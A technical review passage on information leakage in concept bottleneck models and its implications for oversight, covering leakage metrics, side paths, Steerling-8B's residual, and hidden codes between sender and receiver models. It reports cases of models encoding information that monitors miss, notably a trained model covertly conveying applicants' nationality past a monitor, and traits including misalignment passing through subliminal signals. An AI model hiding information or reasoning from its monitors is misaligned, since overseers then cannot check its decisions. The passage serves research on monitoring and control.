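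*I*(*y*;*ĉ*|*c*) ≤ *I*(*x*;*ĉ*|*c*).

If a bird model's scores revealed who took the photograph, the right side could be large even though the left side was zero. The left side also cannot exceed *H*(*y*|*c*), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. In CUB, the attributes identify nearly every species. When a user reveals the true attributes to Park's latent class model one at a time, its accuracy averages 99.3% over the whole process. The bound is therefore close to zero on CUB, and a low value of the left side there does not show that the scores leak little.

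### Leakage slot by slot

Another research group proposed two scores in 2025 that examine the concepts separately. *Concepts-task leakage* asks how much more a concept's score reveals about the answer than its true value does. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, adopts it in the form

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ;*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ;*y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

and averages the result over all concepts. A value of 0.05 means that a typical score removes about 5 percentage points more of the uncertainty about the answer than it should.

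*Interconcept leakage* occurs when the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value does:

*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ) > *I*(*c*ᵢ;*c*ⱼ), for *i* ≠ *j*.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes leakage in these terms, as extra information about other concepts or the task. In the three-number experiment, the true concepts were independent, so the right side was zero and any information about another concept was leakage. (The formula in Espinosa Zarlenga's paper has *i* in place of *j*, evidently by mistake. It would require a score to reveal more about a concept than the concept's own value does, which is impossible.)

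According to the paper that introduced them, both scores strongly predict how differently models perform when someone corrects their concepts, and do so much better than earlier measures. This is useful evidence because correcting a concept deletes any hidden information in that concept's score.

The concepts-task score can still miss leakage, because it subtracts one total from another. Splitting the information that *ĉ*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ jointly contain about *y* in two ways, as in the proof of the data-processing inequality, gives

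*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ;*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ;*y*) = *I*(*y*;*ĉ*ᵢ|*c*ᵢ) − *I*(*y*;*c*ᵢ|*ĉ*ᵢ).

The last term is the information that the score loses about its own concept. If an encoder drops half a bit about the wing and adds half a bit about the beak that is equally useful for predicting the species, the two cancel and the measured leakage is zero. The same happens if the encoder swaps two equally informative concepts.

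Concepts-task leakage also misses coordinated errors. It would be zero for the earlier sender that reveals whether a bird is over sea or land, even if the background were the answer to be predicted. A version of interconcept leakage that compares the scores with each other would detect a little leakage, because two of the sender's slots share about 0.09 bits although their true values are constant and share none.

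*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs, using one training run for each:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM, which scores combinations of image, concepts and answer | 0.002 | 0.000 |

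The two designs with richer representations leaked more than the standard one, as expected from their greater capacity. ECBM's near-perfect result is misleading because the model predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't have to contain anything extra, but they also don't explain the prediction. Leakage scores are informative only for a model whose output depends on the bottleneck.

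Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead assess leakage through the model's decisions. By their measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a model is leaky when irrelevant information supports those decisions.

### Retraining with shuffled labels

Park uses a simpler test than estimating information. He shuffles the concept labels of the training images, so that a photograph of a ship might get the labels of a horse, but each image keeps its correct class. The shuffled labels occur as often as before and in the same combinations, but they are no longer connected to the images. Park then retrains the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

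Park ran the test on four designs, all with yes-or-no concepts except the last:

- The *hard model* treats the concepts as independent of each other once the image is known.
- The *stochastic model* also learns which concepts tend to occur together.
- Park's own *latent class model* learns typical combinations, such as black wings with a black body, so that correcting one concept updates the others.
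- The *label-free model* learns graded scores that imitate CLIP's, and a linear layer predicts the class from them.

| Design | CIFAR-10, correct labels | CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | CIFAR-100, correct labels | CIFAR-100, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class | 87.7% | near chance | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard | 86.7% | 12.9% | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic | 85.5% | 12.5% | 64.3% | 5.0% |
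| Label-free | 86.7% | almost unchanged | 64.8% | 65.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the label-free model classified images just as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. Its scores raised the chance of naming the right class from 1% to 65.3%, a min-entropy leakage of at least 6.0 bits out of a possible 6.6. The stochastic model leaked at least 2.3 bits by the same measure, although its accuracy varied a lot between runs.

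The contrast between the label-free and hard models probably comes from how they treat very small differences in scores. When labels are random, an encoder does best by predicting each concept's overall frequency for every image, so its scores become nearly constant. The hard model passes on random yes-or-no draws from these scores, which reveal almost nothing about the image. The label-free model rescales each score to vary by a standard amount before passing it on, which magnifies any small differences that remain. Its 892 scores then work like the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues, as coordinates along many arbitrary directions. The digit experiment also relied on small remaining differences, since both of its concepts were constant.

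Corrections also revealed the leak. After a user set 50 randomly chosen concepts to CLIP's labels, the accuracy of the label-free model trained on correct labels fell from 86.7% to 77.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.8% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. The latent class model's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.5% to 67.5% on CIFAR-100. In the label-free model, a correction replaces a score with the average for images that have the same label, which erases the details that the predictor was using.

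Failing the shuffled-label test is strong evidence that a design can work without the meaning of its concepts, but passing is weaker evidence that the design is safe, because the test examines a retrained model rather than the one in use. A hard model with correct labels can still pass extra information through its mistakes. In Park's main experiment on CIFAR-100, the hard model got 15.6% of the 892 concepts wrong, which leaves room for up to 557 bits per image. Park did not run the test on an ordinary soft model, the kind in which Margeloiu and colleagues found the most leakage.

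Leakage occurred in these experiments even though none of the encoders was capable of intent, and even when sequential training gave the encoder no information about the task. An overseer therefore cannot rule out leakage by checking that the encoder's training rewarded only accurate concepts. The experiments used digits, small photographs, birds, x-rays and artificial data, so their percentages may not hold for larger systems. But this kind of leakage requires only a score that varies with the input and a predictor trained on that score.

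## Side paths and the case for tolerating leakage

Some designers let the extra information travel openly, on a separate path beside the named concepts. Papers call this path a side-channel, bypass or residual. It makes the model more accurate, and an overseer at least knows where the unexplained information travels. But it breaks the paired-input rule by design, because the input can now affect the output without going through the readable message.

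### Why designers add side paths

The main reason is that the named concepts rarely determine the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. A concept list is incomplete when *I*(*y*;*x*|*c*) > 0, which means the input *x* contains information about the answer *y* that the true concepts *c* lack.

A side path can also make up for a predictor that is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider a task where the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts determine the answer, but a linear layer cannot compute it from them. If a side path supplies the combinations "first but not second" and "second but not first", the linear layer only has to add them.

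Debot and Marra show that existing designs are versions of one model. An encoder produces concepts *c* and a side-path value *z* from the input, and the predictor uses both:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*x*) *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*c*,*z*),

where the sum runs over all values of *c* and *z*. The designs differ mainly in what *z* is:

- A *hybrid bottleneck* adds unlabelled numbers to the list of concept scores.
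- A *hybrid post-hoc model* first scores each answer from the concepts alone, then adds a correction computed from the input.
- A *concept embedding model* has two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. Both lists vary with the input, so the extra information sits inside the concept's own slot.
- A *concept memory reasoner* learns a set of logical rules about the concepts, and the side path selects the rule to apply.

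These side paths differ greatly in how much information they can carry. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid bird model has 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. The concepts could carry at most 22 bits as yes-or-no values, while the unlabelled numbers could carry up to 16,000 bits if each takes 32 bits to store. A side path that picks one of 16 rules carries at most 4 bits, though the concept memory reasoner lets more through because it averages over its rules according to their probabilities. An overseer who has to accept a side path therefore has good reason to prefer one that chooses from a short list.

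### Measuring reliance on the side path

Debot and Marra measure how much a model's decisions depend on its side path by making each prediction twice, once normally and once with *p*(*z*|*x*) replaced by the average distribution of *z* over the training data. The replacement removes the side path's information about the input. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. A score of 100% means that removing this information never changed the answer. But on a balanced yes-or-no question, two unrelated predictions agree half the time, so a score of 50% can mean complete reliance on the side path.

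The experiments tested several designs on two datasets. In photographs of celebrities, the concepts are facial attributes that do not fully determine the answer. In pairs of handwritten digits, the task is to add the digits, and the concepts are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits and even when their predictors were powerful enough to do without the side path. Models evidently learn to use a side path because it is available, whether or not the task requires one.

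Debot and Marra then added a penalty for any difference between the two predictions. On the digits, models with powerful predictors could now reach high accuracy without relying on the side path, while models with linear predictors could be accurate or independent of the side path, but not both. On the celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered the best accuracy of a linear model only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for the answer "young" had belonged to unlabelled numbers, but with the penalty they belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

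The penalty could cause information to leak through the concepts themselves, which Debot and Marra assume the designer has separately prevented. If the concepts are graded scores, a model could satisfy the penalty by moving information from the side path into the decimals of those scores. The independence score would rise, but monitoring would become harder because the information would now be hidden under a concept's name.

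The score is also an average over ordinary inputs, so it can miss a rare photograph that matters. It measures only the side path's effect on the answer, so a side path that contains the whole photograph scores 100% if the current predictor doesn't use it.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. All performance figures for the model come from the company.

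Just before a language model chooses a token, it has an internal state *h*, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Steerling-8B splits this state into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

The first part, *k̂*, comes from 33,732 supervised concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, and the model learned to predict the labels. The second part, *û*, comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, and each part is the sum of its active concepts' lists, weighted by how active the concepts are. In the finished model, at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts contribute at a time. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h*.

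The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each active concept and the residual. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations".

Guide Labs measures how much each part matters by comparing the absolute sizes of the contributions. On held-out text, the supervised and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the total and the residual for 12.4%. The concepts' share rose from 62% to 85% during the main training run, and a later training stage added the rest. Another Guide Labs page, *Steerling-8B*, gives the concepts' share as over 84%.

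The 87.6% combines supervised concepts, which had names before training, with discovered concepts, which did not. Discovered concepts outnumber supervised ones three to one, and someone has to work out their meanings after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does this by checking which words each concept makes more likely. Until someone has interpreted a discovered concept and tested that interpretation, the concept is hardly more readable to an overseer than a side path.

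A small share of the total can also decide the output. Suppose the concepts give "yes" a score of 7.0 and "no" a score of 6.9, and the residual subtracts 1 from "yes" and adds 1 to "no". The residual changes the answer from "yes" to "no", although it makes up only about an eighth of the total for each word, similar to its share in Steerling-8B.

A better test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. But two versions of a model can have similar benchmark results and still give different answers. If a model gets 70% of questions right both with and without its residual, the two versions could disagree on up to 60% of them. Debot and Marra's score would count those disagreements.

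Guide Labs also trained a smaller model without a residual from the start. It got about 31% of questions right on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with four options, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. It was also persistently worse at predicting text. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual but randomly switched it off during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In Debot and Marra's experiments, a similar method reduced reliance less than their penalty did.

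The residual is what the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original state. In normal use, the last step therefore receives the same 4,096 numbers as it would without the split. The concepts describe the state without restricting what passes through it. If each number takes 16 bits, up to 65,536 bits can pass per token, as in an ordinary model of the same width.

The named concepts can also leak. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. The model would correctly report how much "sports" contributed, but the concept's label would be incomplete. To discourage this, Guide Labs replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels during training, at first always and later half the time. In small test models, phasing out the replacement completely during the main run lowered a rating of how well concepts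 match their descriptions from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 after a final stage that did phase it out.

A language model assigns that rating based on the words each concept promotes. These words are fixed once training ends, but leaked information would be carried by when and how strongly a concept activates, so a concept could get a perfect rating and still leak. Guide Labs also penalises overlap between the supervised concepts and the other two parts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships, so the residual may still encode information about a supervised concept nonlinearly.

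### Reasoning that is not written down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text. The text is a bottleneck with a very large side path, because the model can still access the question and the numbers it stored for each earlier token when it writes its answer. Steerling-8B's configuration stores 32,768 of these numbers per token, or about 524,000 bits if each number takes 16 bits. A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits.

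This side path differs from the one in a bird classifier because the monitor can usually read the question too. The stored numbers follow from the question and the text, so in principle they contain no information the monitor lacks. But the monitor cannot see the computation. A model might choose between two suppliers because of their names, while its written reasoning discusses only price and delivery. The monitor can read the names in the question, but nothing in the written reasoning shows that they determined the choice. Measures of leaked information cannot detect this, because the monitor is not missing any information about the input.

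Guide Labs attributes the problem to training, which does not tie the written explanation to the computation that produces the answer. The architecture partly ties them together, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers and a model can therefore perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. In a long enough calculation, some intermediate results must pass through the text, though not necessarily in a form a person can read. This protection depends on how much a model can do between tokens, and the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

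An overseer can test for the side path by keeping the question and replacing the written reasoning with text about an unrelated problem. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the written reasoning to reach it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the unrelated text may have disrupted the model.

### Benign leakage

In an ICML position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage *benign* if it gives the predictor the information that the concepts lack without interfering with corrections.

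His definition divides a concept's representation into the part that a correction overwrites, *c̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *r*ᵢ. In a hybrid bottleneck, the concept scores are the first part and the unlabelled numbers are the remainder. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency:* *I*(*y*;*r*|*c*) ≈ *I*(*y*;*x*|*c*). The remainders together contain all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the true concepts.
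- *Localisation:* *I*(*y*;*c̄*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ,*ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*y*;*c*ᵢ|*c*₋ᵢ), where the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would. This fails if, for example, the model keeps a second copy of a useful concept in the remainder, where a correction cannot reach it.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It replaces every concept with its true value, leaves the side path alone, and penalises errors in the answer. The link to sufficiency takes three steps:

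1. Given the true concepts and the remainder, the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve is *H*(*y*|*c*,*r*), the uncertainty about the answer that they leave.
2. This equals *H*(*y*|*c*) − *I*(*y*;*r*|*c*). The first term depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower this minimum only by increasing the second.
3. The model computes the remainder from the input, so *I*(*y*;*r*|*c*) cannot exceed *I*(*y*;*x*|*c*). Sufficiency means reaching that limit.

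The argument assumes that corrections overwrite only the concept part and that the predictor is flexible enough to reach the lowest loss.

Localisation has no such derivation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a corrected concept directly is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with no penalty for wrong concepts, but overwrote 22 of its internal units with the true concepts during training. The units came to track those concepts anyway. On average, a unit ranked a random photograph with its concept above one without it 80.8% of the time, where chance is 50%.

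His main test compared the hybrid model (22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers), trained with the new loss, with the independently trained model, which has no side path. The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, against 47.61% for the other model, and the two recognised the concepts almost equally well, with ranking scores of 93.65% and 93.90%. Correcting concepts by hand also improved the hybrid's predictions, but did not improve those of a hybrid of the same size trained without the new loss.

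Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid uses concepts the same way as the model without a side path. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's linear predictor. The two lists had an average of 4.31 inputs in common. Two models without side paths that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared 2.01 with the independent model.

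This is good evidence that the new loss makes the predictor use the concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. A list of the five largest weights leaves out the other 517 inputs, and hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from the unlabelled numbers, however small their individual weights.

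### Corrections that make predictions worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, an October 2026 follow-up co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. Correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

For example, suppose the side path contains a copy of the predicted score for "black wing", along with everything else needed to name the species, and that the wing adds no information about the species beyond what the other concepts provide, so the copy does not violate localisation. During ordinary training, the score and its copy always agree. When a birder corrects the score, the copy stays the same, and the predictor receives a combination that never occurred in training, so its output could be anything.

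Espinosa Zarlenga's loss trains the predictor on fully corrected concepts, but users will usually correct only a few. The follow-up therefore examined partial corrections. It trained hybrid bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models without the loss, correcting every concept raised the average error by 0.0198, in units of the task loss. In models with it, correcting every concept lowered the error by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

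Adding a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error, reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was also small in most cases. At its worst point, the error had risen by an average of 0.0054 with the first loss alone and 0.0004 with both. A birder could probably tolerate this, but an average over many photographs is less reassuring to an overseer who corrects a concept to stop a particular decision, because the correction may still backfire in that case.

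### What the conditions mean for oversight

Espinosa Zarlenga's tests show whether a model is useful and whether people can correct it, but they do not measure how much a sender could hide. Both conditions concern only information about the answer *y*. Suppose an encoder also wrote a random 64-bit key into the 500 unlabelled numbers. The key has nothing to do with the species, so every quantity in the two conditions would stay the same, and the leakage would still count as benign. The predictor could ignore the key and keep its accuracy, while anyone with access to the numbers could read the key.

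Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can raise safety concerns, including shortcuts and privacy violations, but he regards these as general problems of neural networks and sets them aside. That is reasonable for a bird classifier, whose encoder has no intent, but it is a much larger omission for a language model that might have a reason to hide something.

He also answers the complaint that a leaky model's concepts explain only part of its predictions. If concepts are missing, he argues, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, and it is less accurate. He is right about the task, since 22 concepts cannot explain what distinguishes 200 species, whichever model uses them. But an overseer mainly wants to know why the model gave a particular output. In a model with no leakage, the listed concepts fully determine the output, even when it is wrong. Two photographs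 with identical concepts can get different answers from the hybrid, and the readable layer does not show why.

As a compromise based on Debot and Marra's two predictions, an overseer could run the model with and without its side path on every input and examine the cases where the answers differ. This would reveal every decision the side path changed, but not leakage through graded scores. The number of cases to examine depends on how incomplete the concepts are. If the bird hybrid without its side path were only as accurate as the independently trained model, the two answers would differ for at least a quarter of photographs.

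## How sender and receiver come to share a code

A receiver can use hidden information only if it and the sender have a *shared code*, a mapping from messages to extra meaning that the monitor lacks. Simmons's prisoners would have to agree on one before the warden separated them. In a neural network, training can produce the same effect by adapting the sender and receiver to each other. How readily this happens depends mainly on whether the receiver's success affects the sender's training.

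### What crosses the layer during training

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the network, called a weight, the training procedure calculates how the error would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The list of these slopes is the gradient. A part of a network adapts only to errors whose gradient reaches it, and this is where the three training methods of Koh and colleagues differ:

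| Training | Sender learns from | Receiver learns from | Does the task error reach the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept errors | True concepts | No |
| Sequential | Concept errors | The sender's scores | No |
| Joint | Concept errors and task errors | The sender's scores | Yes |

In independent training, neither part adapts to the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out the drawback that the receiver learns from perfect concepts but has to work with imperfect ones when the model is in use.

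Sequential training removes the mismatch, but it lets the receiver learn a code from patterns in the sender's output that the sender was not trained to put there. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* says sequential training reduces leakage because the encoder learns separately from the task. It does reduce leakage compared with joint training, but the digit experiments of Mahinpei and colleagues show that learning by the receiver alone can be enough to cause leakage.

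In joint training, the gradient of the task error *L*_Y passes back through the scores *ĉ* to the encoder's weights θ:

∂*L*_Y/∂θ = ∂*L*_Y/∂*ĉ* · ∂*ĉ*/∂θ.

The first factor is how each score would have to change to help the receiver name the species, and the second is how the encoder's weights affect that score. The concept error pulls the other way, with strength λ. Suppose a crow has a black wing, so the correct score is 1, but the species error would fall at a rate *d* if the total behind the score were slightly lower. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no labels, the concept error pulls the total up with a force of λ(1 − *ĉ*). If the encoder can adjust this bird's score freely, the two forces balance when

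1 − *ĉ* = *d*/λ.

Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the x-rays. If *d* is 0.001, the score settles at 0.9 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. Both scores count as a correct yes, so concept accuracy stays the same. The receiver can also put more weight on the score, which increases *d* and widens the shift. Raising λ shrinks the sender's contribution to the code. But as Koh and colleagues note, a very large λ turns joint training into sequential training, where the receiver can still learn from whatever the scores contain.

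### An early case in image translation

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found a code that had arisen through joint training. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn those maps back into photographs, using about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Training penalised any difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. It also penalised maps that a third network, acting as a monitor, could distinguish from real ones.

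A plain map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, yet the reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, the second network correctly restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that looked solid grey on the map. The network had only the map to work from, and Chu and colleagues found that the map carried the missing details in variations too faint to see. Random changes of about 1% of the brightness range disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did ordinary image compression.

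Both networks contributed to the code. The gradient of the reconstruction error passed through the map to the first network, which learned to write the faint signal. Chu and colleagues also measured how much they had to alter a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The necessary change shrank during training, which suggests that the second network was becoming more sensitive to faint signals.

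They traced the problem to the training objective, which required a perfect reconstruction from a picture that should not contain enough information for one. They suggested that adding a separate image channel for the leftover details, in effect a side path, could fix this. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead filters the hidden signal out of generated microscope images, but loses some genuine detail.

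### Rewards in place of gradients

A gradient can pass through a picture or a list of scores because these can change by small amounts. It cannot pass directly through a choice of words, but a reward can take its place, as in Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the verbalizer and the reconstructor each treat the other as fixed within a training step, so no gradient passes between them. They still adapt to each other over many steps, because the verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the input from its texts, and the reconstructor learns from those texts.

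This probably explains how the reconstructions kept improving in the early runs that produced garbled text. A fresh copy of a language model has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense when given one. If the nonsense differs from one activation to the next, the reconstructor can learn to recover the activation from it, and the reward then favours whichever nonsense gives the best reconstructions.

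The preliminary training on summaries gives both parts English as a shared code, with which they recover about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Later training roughly doubles this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code, although they have not seen this happen.

A monitor can see that something is wrong when the text is garbled, but would get no such warning from a code in fluent text. The penalty for drifting from the initial style discourages garbling, but it may do little against a code that uses only ordinary sentences.

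### A loan decision in two steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compares training with and without a reward that crosses a text bottleneck. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote invented loan applications without the applicants' nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. A frozen copy of the model monitored the text and penalized any reference to nationality, even an implicit one.

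The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. One bit about nationality was therefore enough for a perfect score.

They trained the model in two ways, with the same rewards and penalties:

- In *ordinary reinforcement learning*, the reward for the loan decision also counted towards the text that led to it.
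- In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), each step received credit only for its own reward, so the text earned nothing from a good decision.

Over five runs of each, ordinary training produced scores that should be impossible without knowing the nationality, while MONA reached about the highest score possible without it. Both received almost no penalty from the monitor (below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1). Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. This greatly reduced the performance of the ordinarily trained model but made little difference to the MONA model. The ordinarily trained model's texts therefore conveyed the nationality through subtle differences in wording that the monitor missed.

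The reward from the decision was apparently enough to create the code, and the monitor does not seem to have driven the model to secrecy. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and passed it on covertly. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and that this reluctance shaped what it learned.

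MONA resembles sequential training because the decision step still learns from the texts that the first step writes. The decision step could have learned to read an accidental leak, but the test with changed nationalities showed no sign of one. With MONA, the model loses any reward that depends on coordinating its steps, even in harmless ways. Farquhar and colleagues caution that MONA removes the incentive to coordinate but does not guarantee that no coordination occurs.

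The loan model had to hide only one fact. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that current models learn to hide a message much more easily than they learn to hide reasoning.

### When the receiver does not learn

A sender can develop a code even when the receiver is frozen and cannot learn one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a variant of the loan experiment. They trained only the rewriting step and based its reward on the decisions a frozen model made from the rewritten texts. The covert use of nationality returned. A frozen language model already responds to small differences in wording, and the sender can learn which wording produces the decision it needs.

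A related analysis suggests that the code in the original experiment developed in two stages. Early in training, the model used a strategy that needed little coordination between its two steps and would also have worked with a frozen decision-maker. Later it learned a more effective strategy that did need coordination. A sender may therefore start by relying on how the receiver already responds, and the two can then build on that together.

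Separate agents do not always come to share a code. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each one. The models tried several open and hidden ways of signalling, and their rewards rose when they did, but they never settled on one. The researchers suspect that the training set-up was at fault, so the result is weak evidence that such codes are hard to establish.

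### Codes that come from a common origin

Two copies of the same model can share a kind of code even if no reward or gradient passes between them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. The latest version of their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the basic experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes starts to express a preference for cats too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students with the same base model as the teacher named the cat as their favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers after training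 on a million such sequences. A student from another model family did so in only a few percent of answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before training.

Skills and misalignment can pass this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. According to Nature Asia, students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful output even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

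Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it cannot move away from the teacher's goal, and it moves closer unless the two steps are at right angles. To see why, let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs on the chosen inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

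1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by approximately *J*δ.
2. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is a small positive number.
3. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖². This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the chosen outputs.

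The inputs don't have to be related to the goal, which is why numbers can transmit a love of cats. If the sender and receiver start with different weights, their outputs also differ for many other reasons and respond differently to each weight, so the second step of the argument fails.

The theorem covers only the first small step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises, while real training takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked whether the overlap lasts. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. Their student started from the same weights but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, and only on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, where chance is 10%.

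The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many tiny overlaps add up to a large effect, at least in a small network. Using this method as a defence requires knowing which trait to look for.

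### How much a common origin matters

Shared starting weights turn out to be helpful but not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences from small language models called Pythia. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group whose teacher had no such preference:

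| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the animal. In the last row, chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of students above the comparison group, so some transfer occurs between models with different starting weights. This transfer is usually very weak, though the largest increase in that row was 61 points.

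The theorem therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It also describes plain gradient descent, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no subliminal learning with that method in three larger language models. Subliminal learning appeared in those models only with a method that adapts the size of each step. Tang and colleagues did produce it in Pythia with plain gradient descent, but they used a much higher learning rate. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues themselves consider the mechanism unclear.

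These results matter for concept bottlenecks because the sender and receiver are often closely related models. Anthropic's verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the same model, and one model performs both steps of the loan task. The theorem doesn't directly apply to these systems, because their receivers learn to use the message for a task rather than to imitate the sender. But it does show that text with no apparent connection to a trait can have a specific effect on a model with the same origin as the one that wrote it.

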